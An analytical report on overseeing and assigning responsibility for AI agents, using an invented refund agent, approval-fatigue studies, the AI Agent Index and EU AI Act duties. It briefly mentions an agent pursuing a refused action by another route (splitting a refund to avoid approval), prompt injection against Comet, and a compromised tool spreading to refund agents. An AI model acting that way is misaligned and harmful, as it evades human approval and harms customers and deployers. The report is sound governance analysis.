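For refunds between €100 and €500, the refund agent's record depends on an employee's judgment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of this coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The approval rate alone proves little, since most requests are harmless, but the higher rejection rate for plans suggests that users look at them more carefully.

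A better test is to show people a request they should refuse. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check that uses a model to review each action blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making that check the default. The testers may also have been less careful than people at work, because they had no projects of their own to lose.

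Two independent studies found better but still weak results. Yan had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. Those who had to approve every action let through 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the task. Some of these actions were fairly harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of participants allowed. Only 35% let the assistant read their bank transactions. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to review office tasks and varied how much the approval screen showed.

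| Study | Reviewers and approval screen | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers; ordinary coding prompt | 86.4% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers; short description of the action | 55.0% |
| Yan | 34 people; plain description of every action | 40.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers; combined effect of the action and earlier steps | 24.2% |

If the retailer's employees received 20 refund requests they should refuse, they would approve about eight at the rate in Yan's study and 17 at the rate in Anthropic's. None of these studies involved refunds. Employees may do better if they are trained and have the order on screen, or worse if they have already approved 200 refunds that day.

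Reviewers also seem to approve agents' work more readily with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the share they approved rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Over the same months, approval of human-written code in the same projects declined. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify approving more of it, but the drop in comments suggests that reviewers were also looking less closely.

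Some users stop reviewing altogether. In the small study reported in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval.

Refusing a request does not always stop an agent either. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, after which the agent carried on by another route. If a €240 refund is refused, the refund agent might instead make three refunds of €80, none of which needs approval.

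The most direct remedy is to ask people to review fewer actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500, and argues that reviewers' attention is limited. Reviewers also need written criteria, because people who labeled 125 agent actions as risky or safe agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

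Rules written in advance reduce the number of approval requests only if they allow or forbid some actions outright. In another part of Yan's experiment, participants set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about. The refund agent's record avoids part of this problem by stating beforehand whether the agent may issue the smallest and largest refunds.

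Employees also need to see the right information. Hossain and colleagues give the example of an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. It copies the raw invoices into a file and then asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so a reviewer who sees only this last step has no reason to object. Showing reviewers a full log of earlier steps reduced bad approvals from 55.0% to 32.5%, and a sentence stating the combined effect of the steps reduced them to 24.2%. The second improvement is uncertain because the study was small. With the more informative screens, the typical decision also took 33 seconds instead of 16, and approval of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%. For a refund, the screen could show the price of the order and what the customer has already received, beside the amount requested.

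Other proposals concern the reviewers. The Forum recommends rotating them and testing them on cases with known answers. Yu and colleagues suggest rechecking long unbroken runs of approvals. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds re-examining past decisions and choosing reviewers with the expertise to judge the work. These ideas are sensible, but Yu and colleagues did not test theirs, and the Forum offers no measurements for its own. The invented retailer could start by planting ten false refund requests a month among the real ones. After six months it would have 60 results from its own employees to enter in Section E of the record.

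## What agent developers publish

The invented retailer can test its own employees, but it depends on what other companies choose to release for evidence about the platform and the model. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Staufer and colleagues presented at the academic conference FAccT in June 2026, records how much of that evidence is public for 30 widely used agents. They found no public information for more than half of the safety entries.

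### How the researchers compiled the index

The 2025 AI Agent Index covers 30 products, selected from 95 candidates found using language models with web search. To be included, an agent had to act with some independence, be open to the public, be usable without software engineering skills and handle general tasks. It also had to be significant in at least one way, such as having heavy search traffic or a developer worth at least $1 billion. The index includes 12 chat assistants with tools, such as ChatGPT Agent; 5 browser agents, such as Perplexity's Comet; and 13 enterprise platforms, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, on which businesses build their own agents.

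For platforms, the researchers described the most capable agent that a customer could easily configure. The hypothetical retailer's refund agent might have fewer tools or weaker controls.

Each product has 45 fields. Four record how it met the criteria, and the other 41 fall into six groups: product overview (8), company and accountability (8), technical capabilities (8), autonomy and control (5), interaction with other systems (4), and safety, evaluation and impact (8). Seven of the paper's authors filled them in, dividing the work by field rather than by agent so that the same person judged, say, sandboxing for all 30 agents. A second author reviewed every entry, and the team settled 37 disagreements by discussion. They also had GPT-5.2 search the web for mistakes and checked its suggestions by hand.

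The entries are based on websites, documentation, policies and, where possible, trying demos, but not on experiments. An entry therefore shows that a company has described a safeguard, not that the safeguard works.

Companies had four weeks, from December 12, 2025 to January 11, 2026, to correct the draft entries about their products. Only 23% responded, and only four of 30 offered substantive comments. The Christmas and New Year holidays probably reduced the response. Because the researchers promised to keep the correspondence confidential, outsiders cannot see what the developers disputed.

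In the index, "None found" in a platform's sandboxing field, for example, means that the researchers found no public information about a sandbox, though the platform may have one. They used "None" only when they had confirmed that there was no sandbox. Most of the index's headline numbers are about missing information, so they are weak evidence about what companies do in private. The chart accompanying the overall total uses one color for both labels, so a few of the gaps it shows may be confirmed absences.

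### Where the gaps are

Staufer and colleagues found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields (17%). The eight safety fields were empty in 135 of 240 cases (56%), compared with 8% for all the other fields combined. That comparison is a little unfair, since the other fields include the product's name and website, which are hard to leave blank. The paper's breakdown of the safety fields is more informative.

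| Safety field | Agents with "None found", out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Bug bounty or other way to report security flaws | 8 |
| Guardrails (measures that block harmful actions) | 9 |
| Performance on capability benchmarks | 15 |
| Sandboxing | 17 |
| Types of risk evaluated | 19 |
| Internal safety evaluations | 21 |
| Third-party testing | 22 |
| Known incidents | 22 |

Developers have published some description of the guardrails for most of the 30 agents, but no results from internal safety tests for 25 of them. The invented retailer needs to know both whether the platform has a guardrail and how often it fails.

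Staufer and colleagues also emphasize a gap between capability and safety. Nine of the 30 agents have published scores on coding or computer-use benchmarks, while only five have published internal safety results. Even capability scores are uncommon, as developers publish plenty about what their products can do but much less about how well they do it. The lack of safety results is more worrying for agents that run with little supervision. Of the 13 agents that the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* places at the highest levels of autonomy, only four have any published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

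Enterprise platforms have the largest share of empty safety fields, at 66%, or about five of the eight fields for a typical platform. The share is 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat assistants. Enterprise companies tend to publish security certificates instead. Of all 30 products, 25 had documented compliance with standards such as SOC 2, which concerns how a company protects its customers' data. The retailer would want that assurance because the platform stores its customers' conversations, but SOC 2 doesn't measure how often an agent pays the wrong person. HubSpot had an outside firm test its Breeze agents for security vulnerabilities but published neither the method nor the results.

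The order of the top two categories is uncertain. In February 2026, the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* gave figures from the first version of the paper: 198 empty fields in total, with browser agents at 64%, enterprise platforms at 63% and chat assistants at 43%. Both versions describe the products as they stood on December 31, 2025, so the change comes from the researchers' revisions, not the companies' actions. There are only five browser agents, so each product makes up a fifth of that category. The chat assistants' lead is more certain because it is large in both versions. Much of that lead probably comes from the companies involved, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make seven of the 12 chat products and are among the most thorough reporters on safety. Chat products still vary widely, from Anthropic's Claude Code, which had information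 in all eight safety fields, to Manus and Moonshot AI's Kimi, which had it in one.

### Numbers that disagree

Some of the paper's counts differ between passages, most importantly the number of agents with their own system card. In the main findings, Staufer and colleagues list four: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. In a case study, they count only two, ChatGPT Agent and the Gemini product. Four is the better figure to quote because it appears in both the findings and the project's own summaries, but it is generous. The AI Agent Index does not list Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as a separate product among its 30 agents, and its entry for Claude Code relies on Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, which is a model. A strict count would include only ChatGPT Agent and Codex, both from OpenAI.

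The figures for third-party testing have the same problem. In the text, 23 agents have no information about it and only three have documented tests (Claude, ChatGPT and Codex), which leaves four agents unexplained. The chart shows 22 empty fields instead of 23. Claude Code is not among the three, although its entry cites an outside benchmark that tested whether Opus 4.5 could be made to misuse tools. The count of three may therefore leave out agents whose only evidence concerns the model. For a buyer who wants to know how often there is nothing to read, 23 is the more useful figure, and the researchers repeat it elsewhere.

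The chart shows 21 empty fields for internal safety evaluations, but according to the text, 25 agents have no published results. Both figures could be right if four developers described their testing but did not publish the results. The chart's eight bars add up to 133, two fewer than the total in the text.

These differences don't change the overall picture. A more serious objection is that two of the eight safety fields don't measure safety disclosure very well. The incidents field is empty for an agent with no known incidents, which may be good news, and the benchmarks field covers capability rather than safety. Without those two fields, the chart still has gaps in 96 of 180 entries, or 53%.

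### What an empty field means

Companies may have evidence that they do not publish. A bank that buys thousands of licenses can ask a platform provider for its test reports and sign a confidentiality agreement to get them. The index would still show "None found". Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed internal evaluations, so one cannot conclude from their figures that 25 of the 30 agents went untested. They may also have missed documents in languages other than English and Mandarin.

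A small retailer has less bargaining power than a bank and may have to rely on a platform's public pages when choosing one. The cardholder in the invented example, whose refund goes to somebody else, has no contract with the platform provider or the model developer and no obvious way to ask them for anything. An unpublished test is little more use to either of them than no test. An empty field is good evidence of what an outsider can find out, though not of how the developer behaved.

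Outsiders often can't tell which agent they are dealing with, so they don't know which system card to look up. For 21 of the 30 products, the researchers found no documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with AI. Only seven of the 30 have published, stable technical identifiers that a website can use to recognize the agent, and six use identifiers that resemble an ordinary person's browser. In October 2026, for example, a volunteer reported what might be agents searching five archives of historical newspapers to Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a public log of agent activity on the internet, but could identify neither the model nor the operator.

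The index can also make disclosure look better than it is, because a vague sentence about guardrails fills a field just as a detailed test report would. Filled fields contain 14 words on average. In the project's first edition, *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) did not score developers, partly because they worried that developers might make token disclosures to look good.

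Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is probably not enough and that structured requirements may be needed. Their data support the first conclusion, at least for anyone without private access, but cannot show which requirements would produce useful evidence and which would produce more short entries.

The figures are also nearly a year old, so the count of four agent-specific cards may well be too low by now. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which includes many tests of the model using tools, came out about nine months after the cut-off date. But even a thorough model card would not supply the missing documentation for platforms built on that model.

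### Is disclosure improving?

The first edition of the index described 67 systems as they stood at the end of 2024, with 33 fields for each. Casper and colleagues found a published safety policy for 13 of them (19%), internal safety evaluations for five (7.5%) and external ones for six (9%). The second edition, a year later, covered 30 products, of which 15 (50%) referred to an AI safety framework and five (17%) had internal safety results. The percentages for safety policies or frameworks and for internal safety results both more than doubled, but the comparison is rough because the editions covered different numbers of systems and referring to a framework may not be equivalent to publishing a policy.

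But the number of systems with internal safety results was five in both editions. The percentage rose because the second index was smaller. The selection criteria had also changed. The first edition included 18 academic projects and many specialized coding agents, and it did not require a system to be popular or its developer to be large. The second kept only prominent, general-purpose products, which are more likely to come from companies with safety teams and published policies. Only nine of the earlier fields remained unchanged. A researcher could look for a trend by asking the same questions about the same products in both years, but the published totals are not based on such a comparison.

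The academic projects probably also explain why developers' response rate fell from 36% to 23%. Staufer and colleagues report that academic groups had been especially willing to reply. These groups were also more open with their work, and 16 of the 18 academic projects in the first index had published their code.

Transparency scores cover a longer period for the companies that train models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, ranging from the sources of their training data to the effects of their models after release. The average was 37 points in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025.

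The drop in 2025 is hard to interpret because the researchers changed the indicators for the first time and made several of them stricter. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* gives the same caution. The researchers also added four companies with low scores: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49, so adding them accounts for roughly half of the drop.

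Some of the decline seems to be real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a transparency report, down from 74% the year before.

Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports, which affects how far a buyer can trust the published scores. A model that was trained on the test questions can score well without being good at the task, and a platform provider that repeats the score in its marketing may have no way to check for this.

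Even if a company scores high in the model index, its agents still warrant questions. Companies that sell mainly to businesses did best in that index, and IBM's 95 points is its highest score ever. Yet enterprise platforms have the most empty safety fields in the agent index. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop a running agent for four products in the agent index, including IBM's agent platform, watsonx Orchestrate.

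## Who can set, see and change each control

HubSpot's Breeze is another of the four products for which Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop a running agent. A company that builds an agent on Breeze can write its instructions and choose its tools, but only HubSpot can add a stop button to the platform. It would make little sense to hold the customer responsible for the missing button, or HubSpot responsible for a mistake in the customer's refund policy.

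Both judgments rest on the principle that a company should be responsible for what it can change and for what it knows. Microsoft applies the part about control to AI security, where it says responsibility generally lies with whoever performs a task. Knowledge matters too, because the company that knows about a problem often can't fix it. A model developer may know from its tests that hidden instructions in emails easily mislead its model, but the deployer decides whether the agent reads email. The developer then has to tell the deployer, who has to act on the warning.

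The principle has a loophole because companies choose much of what they control and know. Microsoft notes that an AI provider may offer a security control as a setting, which leaves the customer to configure it correctly. A platform provider that keeps no logs knows less about its agents than one that does, but it should not have less responsibility as a result. The principle therefore has to cover what a company could reasonably have changed or found out. Whoever chooses a default setting also has to be responsible for it, because many customers will never change it.

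### Three agents, three divisions of control

OpenAI controls almost every part of ChatGPT Agent. It runs the model, the surrounding software and the virtual computer on which the agent works. It can set the model's behavior, the terminal's network access and the points at which the agent asks for approval, such as a checkout page. It can also see how people use the agent. If web pages mislead the model too easily, OpenAI can retrain it, tighten the sandbox or add an approval point without needing another company to agree.

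OpenAI doesn't control the websites ChatGPT Agent visits, but it cryptographically signs the agent's web requests so that websites can check where they came from. No other product in the index does this. Users control the request and the approval. However, the same chat window handles simple questions at L1 and actions on websites at L4, and Staufer and colleagues warn that users may not anticipate which requests will have real consequences.

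Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, builds its agent largely on other companies' models. It designs the agent and has direct access to the browser where the agent works, so it can decide when the agent asks for approval and what it may do on a page. It can't retrain the models it rents. Security researchers showed in 2025 that Comet could treat malicious text on a web page as commands. A model that better resists such text would help, but the model developer has to supply it. Perplexity could itself add a sandbox or an approval point, which would also help. The index records no sandbox for Comet and no safety evaluation of the agent, although Perplexity has published research on defending against such attacks.

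Comet's users have less control than ChatGPT Agent's. Comet runs at L4 to L5, and after sending a request, users can't easily step in or redirect the agent until it finishes. Website operators have even less control, because they may have no relationship with Perplexity. Amazon threatened legal action over Comet's failure to identify itself as an agent. Only Perplexity can change how Comet identifies itself, so the duty to identify it as an agent can hardly fall on the user or the model developer.

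HubSpot leaves much more to its customers. When they fill in a Breeze template, they choose the agent's tools, the events that trigger it and whether its actions need approval. HubSpot requires approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it. The platform restricts agents through tool permissions and user roles rather than filters on content, so customers have to supply the guardrails their agents need. The agents work mostly in company databases and customer records, which limits the damage they can do elsewhere.

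HubSpot's customers can't choose the model, because the platform automatically selects one of OpenAI's. HubSpot has only a partial view of what its customers' agents do. If a customer's agent starts sending out the wrong offers, that customer will probably notice first, while HubSpot can investigate the platform and OpenAI can investigate the model. Each of them may need information from the other two to find the cause.

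The hypothetical retailer's refund agent is most similar to Breeze, but a fourth company, which handles payments, controls one of the agent's tools and can see something the other three can't.

### How published guidance divides the work

In Singapore's framework, IMDA holds that organizations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. It suggests dividing tasks within the organization. Senior leaders decide what agents may be used for and what data they may access. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents, while cybersecurity teams set minimum protections and try to break them. Users follow the rules and report faults.

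In one of IMDA's examples, PwC Singapore has three agents that draft sections of internal reports, and it divides responsibility for them clearly, though only among its own staff. A "use case owner" answers for responsible use of the system, and a risk team advises on controls. The technical team builds the system and watches for changes to the model, so that users don't have to. Subject specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it.

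IMDA gives less guidance on outside companies. It tells deployers to agree in their contracts who has which obligations, to ask suppliers what their agents can do and how they handle data, and to look for features such as logs of tool calls. If a supplier can't provide them, the deployer should consider using another product, building its own or giving the agent less access. The drug company MSD limits access in this way. By default, it confines agents that come with outside software to that software, because the supplier may not have tested what they do in other systems.

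The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) divides the work by stage, with a main audience for each. It is joint guidance from six cybersecurity agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies, announced it on May 1.

| Stage | Main audience | Examples of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Developers | Points for human control; a separate identity for each agent |
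| Development | Developers and vendors | Logging by default; a way to return to an earlier version |
| Deployment | Vendors and operators | Gradual release; policies on legal accountability and who owns the risk |
| Operation | Vendors and operators | Monitoring; human approval of high-impact actions |

Vendors correspond roughly to platform providers, and operators to deployers. Vendors appear in three of the four stages, always alongside another party. A vendor and an operator could each read the list of monitoring tasks and assume that the other will do them. The agencies tell organizations to assign responsibility for errors clearly, but do not say who should be responsible. They are firmer about who decides when a person has to approve an action. Designers or operators must make that decision and must not leave it to the agent.

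The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The invented refund agent moves money and reads order histories, so a cautious reader of the guidance might not deploy it.

The large platform companies divide responsibility according to what the customer buys. Customers who use a finished Microsoft service, such as Copilot, must manage how people use it and secure the data. Those who build their own application on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, must also secure that application. If they bring their own model, they are responsible for its security too. Microsoft manages the model over its lifetime for Copilot, but shares decisions about model design, tuning and integration with customers who build on Azure.

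Amazon's cloud company, AWS, uses an older and simpler division. *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, which covers its platform for agents, makes AWS responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer responsible for security "in" it. *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock* likewise assigns incidents in the model service to AWS and those on the customer's side to the customer. This division works well when a data center fails, but it is less helpful when an agent pays the wrong person, because the cause might be the model, the instructions or the way they interact.

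Model developers need to make a similar distinction. OpenAI's system cards, for example, separate model-level safeguards from product-level ones. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from CoSAI, a security project under the standards body OASIS Open, makes model developers responsible for testing the model's safety, documenting its intended use, and publishing its versions and known vulnerabilities.

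These divisions agree most on the deployer's part. IMDA, CoSAI and Microsoft all let the deployer decide what the system is for and make it responsible for governing the data the system uses. Microsoft appears to go further for Agent 365, its product for managing agents. According to the software reseller SoftwareOne (2026), Microsoft supplies the monitoring, policy enforcement and audit tools, while the customer configures them, decides what agents may do and is responsible for the outcomes. SoftwareOne finds this reasonable but warns customers not to treat it as settled. The warning is justified because responsibility for outcomes covers much more than the settings a customer chooses. If a fault in the monitoring software hid a bad refund, for example, the retailer would be responsible for the result even though it could not have repaired the software.

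### Tasks that nobody clearly owns

No company is clearly responsible for some tasks, even when each accepts its own part. The plainest example is AWS's *Configuration and vulnerability analysis in Amazon Bedrock*, which calls configuration and IT controls a shared responsibility in a single sentence, then refers customers to AWS's general shared-responsibility model. CoSAI noted in May 2026 that AWS had published no such model specifically for AI. Microsoft has one for AI in general and another for agents.

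Responsibility for testing the whole agent can also be left unassigned. CoSAI lists each company's duties for controlling an agent's tools and for running it safely. Both lists include simulated attacks on the system, the only entry that CoSAI doesn't assign to a company. IMDA wants agents tested across their entire workflow, in conditions close to real use. For the refund agent, the retailer knows which refunds would be wrong, but the platform provider and the payment company would have to supply test versions of their systems. If the retailer waits for them to offer these, it may never run the test.

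Matching the logs is also easy to overlook. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want a unified log of communication between agents, but warn that tools may act outside what the system monitors. In the invented case, the platform's log shows that the agent requested a €90 refund, and the payment company's records show which account received it. Unless somebody has the job of comparing the two, a refund that went to the wrong account can look correct in both.

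People outside the transaction are in the weakest position. IMDA wants deployers to give users a human contact in case an agent malfunctions or makes a decision they dispute, but the cardholder in the invented example never used the agent. The operator of a website that Comet visits has a similar problem. The retailer could easily publish its contact address where anyone can find it, including people who aren't customers.

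A scenario in the agencies' guidance shows how these gaps can combine. An organization connects an outside scheduling tool to its customer support agent without properly checking what the tool can access. An attacker compromises the tool. The agent relies on saved permission decisions instead of checking each new request, so the attacker reaches neighboring agents that handle billing and refunds. The tool's supplier could have secured the tool, the agent's builder could have made it check every request, and the deployer could have restricted the tool's access. Any one of these steps might have prevented the loss, so each company could plausibly blame the others.

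### A division for the refund agent

The table below applies the control-and-knowledge principle to the invented refund agent. Its last column follows from that principle, so it may omit duties that the law imposes.

| Control | Who sets it | Who can see it | Who must document it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model behavior | Model developer, through training | Developer sees the training and its own tests; the others see what the model produces | Model developer; retailer for its own test results |
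| Default safeguards | Model developer and platform provider, each in its own product | Each company sees its own; retailer sees the settings it can change | Model developer and platform provider, each for its own |
| Instructions | Platform provider writes the standard prompt; retailer adds the refund policy | Platform provider sees both; retailer may see only its own | Each company for the part it wrote |
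| Tool access | Retailer connects the tools; payment company sets what the access key permits | Retailer and platform provider; payment company for its own tool | Retailer; payment company for what the key permits |
| Spending limits | Retailer chooses €100 and €500 | Retailer sees both; platform provider sees the first and payment company the second | Retailer for the amounts; the other two for how they enforce them |
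| Logging | Platform provider decides what the log can record; retailer chooses the settings | Platform provider; retailer as far as the platform allows; payment company for transactions | Platform provider for contents and storage time; retailer for who reviews the log |
| Emergency stop | Platform provider builds it; retailer decides who may use it | Platform provider and retailer | Platform provider for what it stops; retailer for who may use it |
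| Telling customers they face an AI | Retailer, in the chat window | Anyone who opens the chat | Retailer |

Problems with an agent's instructions can be hard to trace when the platform and the deployer each write some of them. For example, the platform's standard prompt might tell agents to resolve every complaint in one conversation, while the retailer's policy is to give refunds only after the goods come back. If the retailer can't see the standard prompt, it may blame the model for early refunds caused by the conflicting instructions. The platform provider should disclose any standing instruction that could conflict with a customer's, though it doesn't have to publish the whole prompt.

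Responsibility for the spending limits is the easiest to divide, because the retailer chooses the amounts and can test each with a trial refund. But different companies enforce the two limits. If the platform fails to hold a €300 refund for approval, the payment company will let it through, because it rejects only refunds above €500.

More than one company can stop the refund agent, with different effects. If the platform has a pause button, the retailer can stop the whole agent. If it doesn't, the retailer can ask the payment company to cancel the agent's access key. That would stop the payments, but the agent would stay in the chat window and might keep promising refunds. For some business platforms, Staufer and colleagues found that the only options were to stop all agents or withdraw the deployment. A retailer with ten working agents would hesitate to do either.

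CoSAI wants every autonomous agent to have an immediate human override. The application developer builds it, and the organization using the agent sets the policy and trains its staff. In CoSAI's example, an incident commander has ten seconds to halt an agent after a safety violation. A small retailer is unlikely to have an incident commander, especially overnight, when the agent is still answering customers. The retailer could instead have the platform pause the agent automatically after, say, 20 refunds in an hour. It could also document who may restart the agent.

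Business platforms generally leave the deployer to provide the notice to customers, according to Staufer and colleagues. The retailer, as the deployer, controls what customers see. IMDA recommends putting the notice in the interface where people interact with the agent, because a sentence in separate documentation is easy to miss. The platform provider could still help by switching on a notice by default.

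### Whether shared responsibility means no responsibility

The table lists eight controls and four companies, so each company could blame the three others. Staufer and colleagues warn that with so many layers, no single entity may bear clear responsibility for an agent. CoSAI describes how the argument usually goes after an attacker gets a chatbot to reveal personal data. The model developer blames the configuration, the cloud company blames its customer, and the team that built the application blames the model's limitations.

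CoSAI would make exactly one party accountable for each component. In the chatbot example, the model developer is responsible for the model's weakness to prompt injection and for documenting it. The platform provider is responsible for keeping the damage from spreading, and the application's builder is responsible for the filters and access controls. The deploying organization is responsible for deciding which data the chatbot could reach and for having an incident plan. Investigators can then ask which of these controls failed, and more than one company may have to make fixes.

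This is an improvement, but CoSAI doesn't apply its rule consistently. For the most autonomous agents, it makes the agent platform and the application's builder share accountability for the agent's behavior. Its summary table also labels some layers as both fully the customer's and managed by the provider. More importantly, assigning an owner to every component doesn't assign one to the incident as a whole, so the person whose data leaked would still have to write to four companies.

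A single named owner for each deployment solves that problem. The World Economic Forum's profile includes a deployment owner, PwC has a use case owner, and IMDA wants each agent's identity tied to a supervising agent, a person or a department. For the refund agent, the owner is the head of customer service. After a mistake, she has to stop the agent, deal with the customer and get the right company to investigate, even if she didn't cause the mistake and can't repair the model.

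When the deployer names someone as the agent's owner, the developer and platform may treat that as a reason to do less. The deployer often knows the least about the model, and a small retailer has little power over a large developer. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* argues that assessing a system before deployment isn't enough, and that organizations also have to monitor it, test it and step in when something goes wrong. An owner who can't do all three is accountable for events she can't influence, so her suppliers should have to provide what she needs to do them.

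Some duties therefore have to be joint, but each company's part should be specific enough to check. An agreement that "logging is shared" is too vague. The invented retailer and its platform provider could agree that the platform records every tool call and stores the record for a year, and that the retailer compares a sample with the payment records every week. If the platform lost the records, or the retailer never looked at them, it would be clear who had failed. It is probably best for the refund agent to have one owner at the retailer, whom customers and suppliers can contact, and for each company to have its own written tasks. Who pays compensation is a separate question, and a court may not follow the companies' division of duties.

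### When the model changes

This arrangement works less well when the model is updated, because the agent's behavior can change while the retailer's settings stay the same. When the model developer releases a new version and the platform provider switches to it, the refund agent keeps its instructions, tools and limits. The payment system still rejects refunds above €500, but the model's decisions on smaller requests may change.

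Suppose the invented retailer receives 1,000 requests a month that it should refuse, each for about €60. The old model wrongly pays 4% of them, or 40 refunds worth €2,400. The new model wrongly pays 9%, or 90 refunds worth €5,400. Every refund is below €100, so no limit stops it and no employee sees it. The agent's card still contains the old test results.

The model developer knows first that the model has changed, and should publish the new version with a description of the differences. The platform provider decides when its customers get the new version, so it should warn them and give them time to test. Only the retailer knows its refund policy well enough to judge the test results. IMDA lists model updates among the changes that should trigger a review, and suggests they may need a full review, while a small prompt change may need less. The retailer should also record the model's version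 beside its own version number for the agent, or "version 1.0" could refer to two agents that behave differently.

Customers can't count on platform providers to warn them voluntarily when a model changes. CoSAI expects model developers to publish their versions and platform providers to report incidents on the platform, but its main list of platform duties doesn't include telling customers about model changes. The security analysts at Securosis criticize AWS for releasing new models together with a change in data retention, without warning. Customers could switch retention on for a whole account with a single command, but they lacked the knowledge to use that control well. Securosis accepts that the setting is the customer's responsibility and objects only to the lack of notice.

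The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want agents to be able to roll back to a version known to work. Developers and vendors have to build this ability, since a customer can't return to a model that the platform no longer offers. On a platform like Breeze, which selects the model automatically, the customer may not be able to choose the version at all. Rolling back also doesn't recover refunds that the agent has already paid.

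The retailer can partly protect itself by testing the agent every week with the same 200 requests, all of which it should refuse. At the invented error rates, the test would show about 18 wrong refunds after the update instead of about eight. If the platform provider can't restore the old model, the head of customer service can lower the automatic limit from €100 to zero. Employees would then have to approve every refund until the retailer has fixed the instructions and the test results have improved.

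## Legal duties to document agents and pass information on

The retailer in the invented example can ask its platform provider for test results and for warnings about model updates. In the European Union, the provider's duty to supply them depends mostly on what the agent is for. The EU's AI Act requires little documentation for an agent that pays refunds, but an agent that sorts job applications will need a technical file, automatic logs and written instructions, even if both run on the same platform and model.

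The Act divides these duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its authority. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret authority as responsibility for deciding whether and how to use the system, which doesn't require technical control. The retailer is therefore a deployer of the refund agent even though it has no access to the model's inner workings. The head of customer service is not a separate deployer, because she acts for the retailer. One company can be both provider and deployer.

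### How the Act covers agents

The Act does not mention AI agents. The European Commission says in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that agents need no separate category because the definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose AI model "are sufficient to cover AI agents". An AI system operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence a physical or virtual environment. A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many other products. The refund agent is an AI system that contains a general-purpose model, so the model developer must follow the rules for models, and the companies that provide and deploy the agent must follow the rules for systems.

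Most of the Act's documentation duties for systems apply only to those it classifies as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its intended use falls within one of eight listed areas, including education, employment and the justice system. The list includes recruitment but not customer refunds.

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so the European Parliament and Council postponed the duties in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days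 before the original deadline.

The table compares the refund agent with a second invented agent, which sorts the retailer's job applications.

| Duty | Refund agent | Hiring agent | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer documents the model for builders (Article 53) | Yes | Yes | 2 August 2025 |
| Provider makes sure people know they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | Yes | Yes, if it communicates with applicants | 2 August 2026 |
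| Provider prepares a technical file, automatic logs and instructions for use (Articles 11 to 13) | No | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Provider and its suppliers agree in writing what information to share (Article 25) | No | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Deployer follows the instructions, supervises the agent and keeps its logs (Article 26) | No | Yes | 2 December 2027 |

### What the model developer has to pass on

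Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep two sets of documents. The first, listed in Annex XI, is for the authorities to see on request. It covers the model's design, training process, data, computing power and energy use. The second, listed in Annex XII, is for companies that want to build the model into their own systems. It covers the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable-use policy, the kinds of input and output it handles, how much text it can process at once and where its training data came from. It also describes how the model can interact with software outside itself, which is the entry most relevant to agents.

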